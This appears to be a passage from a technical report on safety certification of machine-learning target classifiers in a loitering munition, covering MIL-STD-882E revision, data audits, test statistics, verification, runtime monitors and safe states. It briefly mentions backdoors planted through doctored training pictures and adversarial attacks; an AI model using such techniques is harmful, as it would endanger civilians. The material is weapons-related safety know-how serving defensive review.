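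Nagy and Miller list operators who trust the system too much among the ways an AI system can fail. They offer designers a way to examine this problem, called *interdependence analysis*. An analyst breaks the mission into small tasks and uses colours to rate how well the machine and the person can each perform them. The analyst then asks whether the person can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. In the robot example, a person can look at the customer the network has identified and cancel the delivery. Nagy and Miller concede that other systems may not allow this and that a program may then have to accept the risk. They also call final approval "meaningless" if the user lacks the knowledge to judge the machine's answer.

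The munition's operator can observe the vehicle and refuse the attack, but can't predict which vehicles the classifier will misidentify. *The Safety Challenges of Unmanned Autonomous Lethal Weapon Systems*, a conference abstract by the chair of the Navy's software safety panel and two contractors, warns that human control needs more careful redundancy as operators and weapons move further apart in space and time.

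A program seeking credit for its operator could test how often operators catch the classifier's errors. In a trial, testers could plant wrong marks among correct ones, at the speed and picture quality of a real attack, and count how many the operators approve. If operators approve 10 of 200 wrong marks, the error rate is 5 percent under those conditions, which gives some support for a less demanding category. If they approve 130, a reviewer has good reason to treat the approval as part of the classifier. Crews who know that testers have planted errors will probably be more alert than crews in combat, so the trial is likely to understate the error rate.

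The same problem arises with software that uses no machine learning. The Patriot crew in 2003 trusted a classification that came from written rules. The rating should therefore give little credit for an operator who can't check the machine's answer, whichever kind of software produced it. Machine learning makes the problem harder mainly because nobody can tell the operator in advance which answers to doubt.

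### The revision of MIL-STD-882

The Air Force's January 2021 draft of revision F would have gone furthest towards a separate rating. Green reports that it included an AI criticality matrix and an "Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index", both still under development. The draft defined some safety tasks for contractors but had no finished level of rigor for AI. It doesn't show how the new index would have differed from the old one, so nobody can say how the munition would have been rated under it.

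In February 2021, a month after the draft, Pentagon standardization officials decided to set up a joint working group on the standard. They approved its charter that September, and it first met in October. The group has voting members from the services and the Missile Defense Agency, among others. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities and the Pentagon's chief AI office advise it. US law requires federal agencies to use standards from outside government where practical, so the group had to consider replacing 882E altogether before working on changes such as adding machine learning.

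That search ended in December 2022, when the group rejected the one serious candidate, GEIA-STD-0010. The standard has no mandatory risk matrix. Hales also faults it for giving too little guidance on hazard analysis for hardware, software and people, and for not requiring approval of a risk before people are exposed to it. In March 2023, the Pentagon's standardization council told the group to ask standards bodies whether they could write or adapt a suitable standard. It also asked for a list of 882E's gaps.

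The group expected the gap analysis to take two or three months, but it was still discussing the results more than a year later. According to DeLuca and Vega, a technical team led by the Air Force and Navy had given each of the 62 gaps a priority and a rough correction, and the voting members had scheduled six meetings between August and October 2024 to discuss them. The request to standards bodies had still not gone out. The two officials' slides do not list the gaps, so the public can't tell how many concern machine learning or whether a separate AI index is still under consideration.

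The Air Force would publish any revision in stages, starting with 882F and then deciding what belongs in 882G. Mutuel's 2024 plan lists machine learning as a subject for 882F, alongside civilian harm, but some of the machine learning material might come later. Green reproduces an August 2023 list of possible updates that includes rigor tasks for AI, a safety data management plan and a machine learning handbook, but no separate index. This is slight evidence that the work was moving towards new tasks and away from a new rating.

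882F does not seem to have been published as of early October 2026. In September 2025, the web page of USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, still described the group as updating 882E. An Air Force supplement of 1 May 2026 (Department of the Air Force, 2026) still refers to 882E for its definition of High risk.

A program office that must rate a classifier this year can add the Navy engineers' three columns and the contractor's data analysis to the existing tables without anyone's permission, because both only add work.

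## Gathering evidence for a trained network in place of code inspection

After a program and its reviewers agree on an index for the classifier, the developers have to produce the evidence required for that index. The most detailed public list of this evidence is an appendix to the 2018 guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities. It contains more than 80 tasks and shows which indexes require each one.

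The Authorities had in mind software that people write line by line. A neural network on a drone has two parts. The first is an ordinary program, often quite short, that takes a picture from the camera, resizes it, does the multiplication and compares the scores. The second is the file of trained weights. The last two columns below are a judgment of how well the main tasks would work on each part.

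| Task | Indexes that require it | Program that runs the network | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace safety requirements to the code | 1, 2, 3 | Works | Fails |
| Check that every variable has a predefined behaviour | 1 | Works | Fails |
| Look for dead code and undesired paths | 1 | Works | Proves little |
| Walk through the code and inspect it for faults | 1 | Works | Fails |
| Run every statement in tests | 1, 2, 3 | Works | Proves little |
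| Exercise every condition and decision | 1, 2 | Works | Proves little |
| Test abnormal inputs and failures | 1, 2 | Works | Works in part |
| Link every safety requirement to a test | 1, 2 | Works | Works if the requirement is measurable |
| Check simulations against real hardware and data | 1, 2 | Works | Difficult |

A less critical index gives less relief than 882E's summary suggests, because the Authorities also expect code tracing at index 3 and condition coverage at index 2. This weakens the Navy engineers' plan to redesign weapons so that learned functions fall to index 2. The interlock and advice-only designs of the loitering munition would both require tasks that a network can't satisfy, unless the government office and the developer agree to tailor those tasks out.

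### Which tasks still work

Inspecting the program that runs the network is worthwhile. Suppose the engineers trained the classifier on pictures that store colours in the order red, green, blue, but the drone's camera software supplies them as blue, green, red. The network would still produce confident scores, but many would be wrong. A reviewer who compares the two pieces of code can find this in an afternoon. Several of the Authorities' inspection questions can help find such faults, including whether the timing is right, whether two processors can overwrite the same data, and whether corrupted data could lead to a wrong decision. A damaged weights file is one example of corrupted data, and a checksum can detect it before launch.

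The design tasks also apply to a trained network. Developers can keep it in a separate partition from the code that starts the dive and check that the network finishes its calculation on time when the processor is busy.

Requirements tracing fails because the weights don't divide up by requirement. Every weight can affect every score, so a developer could trace "mark no civilian vehicle as military" only to the whole weight file. A reviewer would learn nothing from a tracing table filled in that way.

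Checking for undesired functions is similarly difficult. Engineers can easily find and remove units that output zero for every test picture, which is roughly equivalent to deleting dead code. More seriously, the network might do something nobody asked for, such as treating any vehicle with a certain painted symbol as civilian. It might have learned this by accident or because someone planted doctored pictures in the training data, and reading the code would not reveal it.

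Coverage tests run normally on a trained network but prove little, since a few pictures exercise every branch of its arithmetic. Testers could set a harder goal by treating each unit as a decision, in which it either passes its total on or replaces it with zero. But a network with 10,000 such units has up to 2^10,000 combinations of on and off units, and no test set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

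Testing with abnormal inputs is only partly effective for a trained network. Testers can feed the program a blank frame, a truncated file or a picture of the wrong size and check that it reports a fault. For ordinary software they would also try values outside the permitted range, but an unusual picture, such as a tractor in a blizzard, contains only permitted pixel values, so a range check would not reject it.

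### Replacing the written specification

Because the training pictures replace a written specification, the National Academies ask designers to specify them as carefully as code. Designers first define an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system may run, and then divide it into scenarios. For the munition, one scenario might be a farm vehicle on an unpaved road, in snow, at dusk, seen from 400 metres.

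For each scenario, the designers state how many pictures they need and how the pictures must vary. They can estimate the number from a *learning curve*, which plots a component's accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose the error rate is 8 percent with 1,000 pictures, 4 percent with 10,000 and 2 percent with 100,000. If it kept halving with each tenfold increase in data, reaching 1 percent would take a million pictures and reaching 0.1 percent about two billion. A team that sees this curve early will probably settle for a modest accuracy target and put its money into other parts of the weapon that can catch the errors.

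Unlike a collection of pictures, the catalogue gives reviewers a document they can check for omissions, such as a missing entry for snow. But it includes only what its writers thought of, and the National Academies warn that systems in open environments will encounter new things even inside their operating domain. Their study recommends having several teams draw up requirements independently, because close agreement between them is some evidence that the catalogue is sound.

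A second weakness is that no set of examples covers every picture. The method assumes that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs. Neural networks often behave this way, but they are not guaranteed to.

### Auditing the training data

If the data is the specification, somebody has to review it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) gives a role in this review to government testers, who should learn how developers cleaned, converted and split the data, and look for mislabelled pictures, missing categories, too few examples and signs of tampering. A *data card*, a short structured record of where the data came from and how the developers processed it, helps them do this.

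One fault testers look for is false detection of objects that appear too often in the training pictures. Engineers call this *giraffing*, after networks that detected giraffes in pictures without any. A munition classifier trained mostly on pictures of military trucks could be prone to the same error, with more serious consequences.

Weapon programs with too few real pictures often generate synthetic ones. A tester can compare the two sets with principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a dataset varies. If synthetic snow scenes vary in very different ways from real ones, the generator probably has a flaw. A match is weaker evidence that the generator is sound, because a network may rely on a small detail that the comparison misses.

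An audit would find the gap in the munition's data only if someone had recorded the place and season of each picture. Even then, it would show only what the network had the chance to learn, not what it learned. The department's policy on modelling and simulation, DoDI 5000.61, requires programs to verify, validate and accredit data as well as models, but the guidebook notes that, at the time of writing, there was no official guidance on how to do this for data.

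### Test pictures that the developers have never seen

Developers usually keep 10 to 30 percent of their data out of training. The Department of Defense recommends splitting this portion so that the developers test on one part and an outside organisation holds the other. The outside set matters because developers who see a poor test result will change the network and try again, and after twenty rounds they have in effect tuned the network to their own part.

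The department also wants testers to verify that the training and test portions are statistically similar. This is a good way to find out whether a network has memorised its training pictures, but it cannot reveal a gap that all the portions share, since a random tenth of a desert collection contains only desert pictures. The National Academies ask for more independence, with a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own pictures. That team might take pictures during an Alaskan winter, or at least question why the original collection has none.

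A program needs one test set from places the developers chose and another from a place they didn't. It should expect a worse result on the second and report that result to the board, because the crew's first pictures will also come from a place the developers didn't choose.

### Looking for failures on purpose

A weapon test usually covers a range of conditions by sampling points within it. If testers fire a shell at 5, 10 and 15 kilometres, they can estimate its accuracy at 12, because accuracy changes smoothly with range. The Department of Defense warns that this assumption does not hold for neural networks. Small changes in a picture can abruptly change a network's answer, and the network can perform badly anywhere in the range of inputs, including between two points where it did well. Interpolation therefore tends to make the network look more predictable than it is.

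The department asks testers to report average and worst-case performance separately and to use different methods for each. For the worst case, they can use a search tool that uses each result to choose the next input, so that it moves towards failures. It might start with a tractor that the network labels correctly and vary the angle, light and distance until the label changes. Existing tools for this search need a simulated test environment that the weapon program has already accredited.

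Testers can also check whether a network relies on shortcuts. The National Academies describe a network that had learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A munition classifier could learn that vehicles on dirt tracks are military if most of its military pictures came from training ranges, and it would still score well on test pictures from the same ranges. Testers can check for this by pasting a tractor onto a dirt track and a tank onto a paved road and seeing whether the label depends on the vehicle or the road. They can also use tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the label.

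An enemy can look for failures too. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has made small changes designed to fool it. According to the National Academies, researchers have not got much above 70 percent on one well-established benchmark. This figure is a poor guide to everyday error rates, because civilians don't alter their vehicles to fool a classifier. But it suggests that a board should give little weight to a network's correct answers when judging how it will perform against an enemy who has had time to study it.

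If the simulation is accurate, any failure these tests find is real, but when they find none, the testers learn only that their search didn't reach one.

### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

A *novelty detector* is the closest thing a network has to a range check on its inputs. It is a second component that compares each new picture with the training data and raises an alarm if the picture looks too different. The National Academies want one for each learned component, along with a separate detector that checks whether the system is still inside its operating domain.

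A novelty detector has the same weakness as the network it protects. A network that sorts vehicles learns only the features that separate its categories. If the training pictures did not vary in some respect, such as whether a vehicle was towing a trailer, the network may represent a truck with a trailer exactly as it represents one without, in which case the detector would find nothing unusual.

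Developers can't easily test a detector meant to flag unfamiliar inputs. They can leave some kinds of vehicle out of the training data and see whether the detector flags them, but this only shows how well it handles the unfamiliar cases they thought of. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check, before deployment, whether those cases represent the ones the system will meet.

False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose it flags 95 percent of unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones. Among 1,000 vehicles, ten of them unfamiliar, it would raise about 59 alarms, of which nine or ten would be real. An operator who has seen about five false alarms for each real one may start ignoring the alarms.

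The study also calls for *calibrated* scores, meaning that when a classifier gives "military" a score of 0.9, that label is correct about 90 percent of the time. Calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data has to resemble what the weapon will encounter in use. A classifier calibrated in the desert may therefore be badly overconfident in snow.

Checking that a munition is within its operating domain is sometimes much easier than recognising a new kind of vehicle. The munition can get the date and its position without a neural network, and hand-written code could compare these with the seasons and places that the tests covered. How the weapon should respond to an alarm depends on the rest of its design.

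### Proving things about small networks

Formal verification aims to prove that a program has a certain property for every input in a range, rather than testing only some of them. For a classifier, the usual property is that small changes to a given picture can't change its label.

A verification program calculates limits on each unit's total when the network's inputs vary by a set amount. For example, a unit with inputs 0.5 and 0.3 and weights 2 and −1 has a total of 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the total can range from 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The total stays above zero, so the unit always passes it on unchanged. The program carries these ranges through every layer and checks whether the score for "civilian" always stays above the score for "military".

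Larger changes are harder to verify. If each input can change by 0.3, the total runs from −0.2 to 1.6, and the unit might or might not replace it with zero, so the verification program has to consider both cases. Twenty units in that state can produce more than a million combinations, and a thousand can produce far more than any computer could list. Practical tools use approximations to rule out most combinations, but verification still gets harder as networks grow.

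The Department of Defense gives the example of Neurify, which verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. Newer tools have gone further, but the National Academies concluded in 2025 that these methods do not scale to large, deep networks. Vision networks can have hundreds of millions of weights. A proof may also not hold on a drone's processor, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while the processor rounds its numbers, often coarsely to save time.

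Size is one obstacle to proving how a network behaves. Another is that nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a tractor", so engineers can't state the property they care about most. They can prove that changing each pixel slightly won't make the network classify a particular picture of a tractor as a tank, but that proof doesn't cover snow, which changes nearly every pixel by a lot.

Formal verification is more useful for a small network whose inputs have names and units. Suppose the munition had a second network that used speed, height and distance to the launch point to choose when to begin the dive. An engineer could try to prove that, for every combination of speed and height, the network never begins a dive within 500 metres of the launch point. A proof would be strong evidence, provided the navigation system reports the distance correctly. Reviewers might also ask why the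 program needed a network for something that a few lines of ordinary code could do.

### How many trials a claim needs

Because most of these substitutes are tests, the board will want to know how much a given number of successful tests shows. At 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate *p* still consistent with a clean record in *n* independent trials is the one that makes the chance of such a record 5 percent:

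(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

In the table below, the last column assumes that a test team can record 60 separate vehicles a day.

| Claim: fails less often than | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 60 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 days |
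| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 137 years |

A rating of "Improbable" in 882E's risk table would require the level in the last row, which no field test of a classifier could demonstrate.

A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials, instead of 3,000, to support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence. Testers should decide in advance which test they are running. A team that plans for 3,000 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 4,740 has two chances to pass, so its real confidence is closer to 92 percent.

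The claim also has to hold in each scenario. Four kinds of terrain, three levels of light and four kinds of weather make 48 combinations. At 3,000 trials each, the program needs 144,000 trials, which would take more than six years at the same pace. If it accepts a rate of one in a hundred, it needs 14,400 trials, or about eight months. If it instead pools all the trials, good results on thousands of easy pictures in clear weather can hide a bad result in fog.

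The munition's classifier is very unlikely to achieve a clean record anyway. A network that mislabels 2 percent of pictures has about one chance in 400 of getting through 300 independent trials without a mistake. Its measured error rate is still useful, since 40 errors in 2,000 pictures imply, at 95 percent confidence, a true rate below about 2.6 percent for pictures of that kind. The arithmetic for clean records applies better to the complete chain, because the weapon would attack a civilian vehicle in view only if the classifier, the hand-written check and the operator all failed in the same trial.

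Showing that a system has a very low failure rate takes far fewer trials if its safeguards are tested separately than if they are tested together. If the classifier and a second check each fail less than once in 1,000 trials, and their failures are independent, both fail together less than once in a million. Testing them separately takes about 6,000 trials in total. This method works only if the failures are independent, which is doubtful when the second check is an operator who sees the classifier's marks.

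### Why repeated pictures and simulation count for less

The formula assumes independent trials, but pictures from a video are far from independent. Suppose a test aircraft films 30 vehicles for ten seconds each and saves ten frames a second, giving the team 3,000 pictures. If the classifier gets the first frame of a vehicle right, it will probably get the next 99 right too, because they show the same vehicle from almost the same angle.

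Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of pictures of each vehicle, and *r* measures how strongly errors on two pictures of the same vehicle are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* = 100 and *r* = 0.5, the 3,000 pictures count as about 59 independent ones. If the network makes no errors, the team can then claim a failure rate of 5 percent, fifty times worse than the one in a thousand it might have claimed. If *r* = 1, the team has 30 independent trials and can claim only about 10 percent.

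Testers can't measure *r* from a test with no errors, so the safest rule is to count each vehicle as one trial. Even that can overstate the number of independent trials if all 30 vehicles drove past on the same afternoon. A board that receives a claim based on thousands of pictures should ask how many different vehicles, places and days they came from.

Simulation seems to offer a way around these numbers, because a computer can fly a million attacks overnight. The Department of Defense quotes a Defense Science Board study that recommended simulating thousands of cases and then flying real tests to confirm that the simulation matches. The difficulty is how few real tests there are to match. A real failure can happen in two ways: the simulation also fails, or the simulation and reality disagree. So

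real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose a million simulated attacks produce no failures. The failure rate in simulation could then be as high as about three in a million. If the team repeats 300 of those cases with a real drone and the results all match the simulation, the true rate of mismatch could still be as high as 1 percent. The team can therefore claim only that the real weapon fails in no more than about 1 percent of attacks, and running another million simulations wouldn't lower that limit.

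Simulated and real results are more likely to differ for a network than for most software. Networks can respond to fine texture or noise in a picture that people ignore, so simulated scenery that looks convincing to a person may be a poor test. The department adds that the most faithful simulations run the weapon's actual software in real time, which the government can do only if it has bought the rights. Both the department and the Authorities expect programs to check the simulation against real data.

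Simulation is still an inexpensive way to find failures, and one simulated attack on a school bus is enough reason for engineers to revisit the design. Simulation is much weaker as evidence that failures are rare.

### What the 2025 documents leave open

The Department of Defense divides testing into four steps: evaluate the data, evaluate the model, test the whole system, and track its performance after fielding. It wants testers involved before the contract, partly so that the government buys access to the training data. Without that access, testers may be unable to run the network on images they choose, and would have to look for its weaknesses by testing the complete weapon.

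The guidebook is advice for testers and sets no pass marks. Its first edition has little on safety review beyond a table of the information about a network that each kind of certification requires. The safety entries include data coverage, predictability and worst-case behaviour. None covers how developers built the model, although a reviewer would want to know, for instance, whether they had tuned the network to its test set. For safety engineering practice, the guidebook refers readers to 882E, which has no guidance on machine learning. A fuller discussion is promised for a later edition. According to the guidebook, no published procedures exist for accrediting a machine learning model, so a program office can follow its advice closely and still not know what a board will accept.

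The National Academies go further and conclude that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. Training usually minimises average error, so a network that does well in common situations can still do badly in rare ones. The study recommends that developers set an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where mistakes do more harm, and verify each separately. It covers systems such as cars and robots, and a weapons board need not adopt its conclusion for every use of a network. But if the classifier were the only thing preventing an attack on a civilian vehicle, the conclusion would be hard to dispute.

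Neither document resolves the paperwork problem under MIL-STD-882E. If a program replaces code inspection with a data audit, the inspection still counts as not done unless the program has tailored it out. The program should therefore propose its substitutes in writing, as tailored tasks, before the tests begin. A good proposal would name the task that doesn't work for a trained network, the substitute, and what the substitute can't show.

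### How Army armaments engineers fit AI into materiel release

The Army has to certify that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before issuing it to soldiers, a process called *materiel release*. Werner (2023), in *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI*, describes how the Army's Armaments Center, which develops guns and ammunition, planned to put weapons with learned components through it. He argues that the existing process already covers most of what the Pentagon's AI principles require. The safety documents include a safety data package and the fuze board's certificate, and the evidence of suitability includes a software quality statement and a reliability statement.

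The center's engineers used standard quality-control methods to look for what was missing. They interviewed the offices involved in release, listed the ways AI could fail, and narrowed the causes to 12 critical ones. This led to a plan with just over 100 initiatives on subjects such as data sets, test methods, contracts and training.

Two companies also received six-month contracts to work out how to qualify models and data for safety-critical armaments. One concentrated on data cards and *model cards*, which record a model's purpose and known weaknesses. The other proposed measurements, six of which rate the data by how consistently things are named, how many values are missing, how accurate the recorded values are, how accurate the labels are, what fraction of the samples are unique, and how evenly the categories are represented.

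These measures would catch many ordinary faults, but the munition's desert pictures could score perfectly on all six, because none of the measures covers whether the pictures represent the places where soldiers will use the weapon. The uniqueness measure might also miss the problem with video, since two frames taken a tenth of a second apart count as different pictures.

The second company's *safety score* gives a weight to each of the four possible outcomes: a correct mark, a wrong mark, a missed vehicle and a vehicle correctly left alone. Werner doesn't give the weights, but which of two classifiers scores better can depend on them. For example, among 50 military and 50 civilian vehicles, the munition's classifier would make about one wrong mark and miss five military vehicles, while a stricter version might average a quarter of a wrong mark and miss 15. In the table, a missed vehicle adds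 one point, correct answers add none, and a lower total is better.

| Cost of a wrong mark | Original classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15 | 17.5 |
| 100 points | 105 | 40 |

The original classifier looks safer if a dead farmer counts for 10 points, and the stricter one looks safer if a dead farmer counts for 100. Someone has to decide how many missed enemy trucks should count as much as one dead farmer, and that person probably shouldn't be the contractor who calculates the score.

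Werner gave his presentation in September 2023, when a second round of contracts was still planned, and he named no weapon with a learned component that had been through the process. He did say that a released system may be used only as intended and that any other use requires a new evaluation. That rule could stop a crew from launching a desert-trained munition over snow, but only if the release documents describe the desert as part of the intended use.

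## Limiting what a learned component can cause

When tests cannot show that a network is safe enough, designers can surround it with ordinary code that keeps its mistakes from doing harm. Reviewers can inspect that code, so the argument for safety depends less on the network. In the loitering munition's interlock design, for example, hand-written code on a separate processor can block a dive request from the classifier.

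The fullest official advice on such limits is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). Its *precepts* are short rules for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems. A program that departs from a precept should record its engineering reasons and have them approved by the official who accepts the risk. The previous edition, *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), left out missiles and covered only systems that could return or be recovered, so it probably didn't apply to a drone that destroys itself. The 2021 precepts call for safe recovery only "if recovery is intended", which suggests they cover expendable drones too.

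The central idea in the newer guide is the *deterministic checkpoint*, where an operator or software reviews the learned component's planned action and can stop it. One example comes from ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, in which trusted code monitors a complex function that engineers can't fully verify. If the function is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control to something simpler, such as an autopilot that turns the drone back towards the middle of its area.

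A frozen classifier is normally deterministic too. A checkpoint is easier to trust because a reviewer can compare its code with a written requirement.

### From the camera to the dive

Ordinary code can run some checks before a picture reaches the network. It can reject a damaged picture and, if pictures carry a time stamp, an old one. If a picture is ten seconds old, a truck moving at 15 metres per second is 150 metres from where the picture shows it.

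Recognising an unfamiliar scene is harder. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) proposes that the system estimate its own uncertainty and, when it is high, alert the operator and return to manual operation. The Department of Defense similarly suggests rejecting any output outside set confidence limits and leaving the decision to a person. On the munition, code could hide any box whose score for "military" is below 0.95. This would remove some wrong marks, but the network might still give a snow-covered tractor a score of 0.99. Johnson reports no tests of her proposal, so a board should not treat such a check as a limit on what the network can cause.

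Once the network has marked a vehicle, written rules can limit what the drone does next. The department recommends limits on how long an autonomous function runs, where it operates and how it can move the drone. According to *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018), an Army presentation to a fuze conference, whoever assigns a task sets its limits and checks them again when the machine produces a plan. The operator does the checking if they approve each action, and separate deterministic software does it when no person is in the loop.

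The munition's crew could draw a permitted area on a map, set start and end times, and mark no-strike zones around a hospital and a village. Before each dive, the code would compare the vehicle's estimated position with the map and the current time with the permitted hours. The code would handle only a few numbers, so testers could try every kind of case, including a vehicle exactly on the boundary.

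Even a simple boundary depends on assumptions about how the drone moves. Suppose the drone flies straight at the edge of its area at 50 metres per second, and the monitor takes two seconds to react. In a 45-degree bank, the radius of its turn is

*v*² / (*g* tan 45°) = 50² / 9.8 ≈ 255 metres

The monitor must therefore act at least 355 metres from the edge, which allows 100 metres for the reaction and 255 for the turn. A tailwind of 10 metres per second increases the distance to about 460 metres. If an engineer left out the wind, the code could implement the 355-metre limit correctly and still act too late.

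*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) shows the same dependence on assumptions. The researchers limited a network's outputs and worked out every way an encounter between two aircraft could unfold. They proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical advice could be safe as long as the aircraft stayed within assumed limits on their motion. When they relaxed those assumptions, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

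Written limits can also expose a network's mistakes. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes an exhaustive comparison between a collision avoidance network and rules that researchers had proved safe. In one case, the network advised a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at that rate. A monitor that applied the proven rules in flight could have blocked that advice.

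The munition's last automatic checkpoint comes just before the dive. The Department of Defense recommends that safety-significant commands require at least two independent messages in the right order. The operator might select a vehicle with one control and order the dive with another. The checkpoint would then confirm that both commands had arrived in order, that the vehicle was still inside the area, and that the picture was recent. It also needs a safe response to a failed check, such as making the drone resume circling.

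After the dive begins, the operator's abort command should go directly to the flight code, so that a busy or faulty classifier can't delay it. The abort should also put the drone into a safe state, and testers should check that it does. If one drone in a group ignores a command sent to the whole group, the operator should be able to abort that drone alone.

Fornoff's 2018 draft stated that the operator "must" be able to abort the mission. In the 2021 version, the operator "should" have that ability "if appropriate and feasible". Most of the draft's design rules also changed from "shall" to "should". A program office that wants the operator to be able to abort should therefore put that requirement in the contract.

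### Choosing a safe state when the link fails

A *safe state* is one whose risk is acceptable for what the system is doing at the time. An armed warhead can be in a safe state during an attack but not in a storage magazine. In one Department of Defense example of a poor choice, an unmanned boat with a snapped steering cable spins in circles until it runs out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have been better. In another, an aircraft that loses its link and has no return point programmed keeps flying until it is out of range.

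If the munition loses contact before any attack is approved, it might be better for it to ditch in an empty area that the crew picked before launch. Many surveillance drones fly home when they lose contact, but the munition would be bringing a live warhead back to its crew. The crew would have to record where it ditched, because an unexploded warhead could be lying there.

If the link fails during an approved dive, the choice is harder. The department recommends that approvals expire and that a drone with communication problems not choose new targets. It based this advice on the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, so programs should also check the 2023 text. Suppose a dive takes 20 seconds and the drone needs four seconds to pull out. The drone could pull out automatically if the link fails in the first 16 seconds, and carry on if it fails later, when there is no longer time to abort.

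This rule would greatly reduce the danger to civilians who arrive after the link fails, but it would also let an enemy protect a truck by jamming the link. A program unwilling to accept that drawback can let the dive continue, but someone then has to accept the risk to people who reach the target during those 16 seconds.

### Hazards that a boundary leaves in place

The table applies these limits to the munition's hazards.

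| Hazard | Limit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks a vehicle outside the permitted area | Area check before the dive and in flight | A wrong map or a wrong position |
| The drone attacks a place that the enemy has left | Time window, expiring approval | The enemy leaves before the window closes |
| The drone attacks a vehicle beside a hospital | No-strike zone | The hospital is missing from the list |
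| The link fails during a dive | Automatic pull-out | Civilians arrive in the last four seconds |
| The drone attacks an allied truck inside the area | No-strike zone around known friendly positions | The truck has moved or has not reported its position |
| The drone attacks a farmer's truck inside the area | None of these rules | The classifier and the operator both make a mistake |

The area check uses no information about the classifier's input. If the position and the map are right, it almost eliminates attacks outside the boundary, however badly the classifier performs.

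Inside the boundary, the area check helps only by reducing the number of vehicles the drone sees. On the road with 495 civilian vehicles and five military ones, the classifier would mark about ten civilian vehicles. If a scout has seen that all five military vehicles are on one fifth of the road, and the crew limits the drone to that part, it will come across about 99 civilian vehicles and mark about two. The share of marks that fall on civilian vehicles drops from 69 percent to about 31 percent. This is a big improvement for a few lines of code, but the people in the two civilian vehicles still marked are in as much danger as before.

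### Why a second check on identity may fail with the first

Rules about place and time cannot distinguish a farmer's truck from an army truck in the same field. A person or device has to identify the vehicle, and either can make a mistake.

A program might add a second network and allow a dive only if both networks label the vehicle military. If each wrongly marks 2 percent of civilian vehicles and their errors are independent, both would be wrong for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of them, or four in 10,000. Engineers who study backup systems often assume instead that some fraction *β* of failures has a shared cause. If *p* is the error rate of each network, the chance that both are wrong is roughly

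*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.02 and *β* = 0.1, this comes to about 0.0023, almost six times the figure for independent errors. Two networks trained on the same desert pictures could share far more than a tenth of their errors, especially over snow. If they shared all of them, the second network would add no protection.

The Department of Defense wants designers to minimise common-cause failures that lead to High or Serious risks. Its examples include navigation, steering and firing controls, which are easier to protect from such failures than perception is. A second steering sensor can have its own wiring and power supply, but the same fog can obscure the view of both cameras on a drone. A heat-sensing camera would help more than a second ordinary one, although it could still confuse a tractor with a military truck because both have hot engines.

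Checks that use different information are better, such as the interlock's comparison with a scout's report. The scout can make mistakes too, and the report needs a time limit because vehicles move. A device that answers a radio query could identify an allied truck, but it couldn't clear a civilian truck, which doesn't carry one. If the device broke down, the allied truck would look like any other vehicle.

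### When a limit justifies a lower control category

A program will want to use these limits to justify a less demanding control category. To leave Category 1, it has to meet MIL-STD-882E's conditions on independence, time and fault detection.

Slides from an NDIA conference represent the categories as fault trees, diagrams of the events that must combine to cause a mishap. A software failure alone is enough to cause a Category 1 mishap, but a Category 2 mishap also requires something to prevent the safety mechanisms from acting in time.

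The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities advise analysts to set the software's failure probability to one in such a tree. If the analyst assumes that the classifier is always wrong, the probability of the mishap is the probability that everything else fails. For an attack outside the area, the remaining safeguard is the boundary code. For an attack on a farmer's truck inside the area, it is only the operator. A program could therefore deserve credit for controlling the first hazard and very little for controlling the second.

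To earn that credit, the program has to show that the limit is independent. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from its autonomous navigation. Separate processors are not enough if they share a sensor. If an enemy transmits false satellite navigation signals, the drone may fly outside its area while both the flight code and the boundary code calculate that it is inside. The boundary code needs another source of position, such as motion sensors that track how far the drone has moved since launch.

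The program also has to compare the time available with the time the limit needs, as in the turn calculation, and test whether the limit detects failures. A well-behaved network may almost never approach the boundary, so hundreds of normal flights could leave the boundary code nearly untested. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis of a hypothetical flight test, addresses this well by planning separate tests in which a scripted controller replaces the network and exercises the boundary and the collision avoidance limit. If the munition's boundary code stopped 300 independent scripted breaches out of 300, the program could claim a failure rate below about 1 percent for breaches of that kind.

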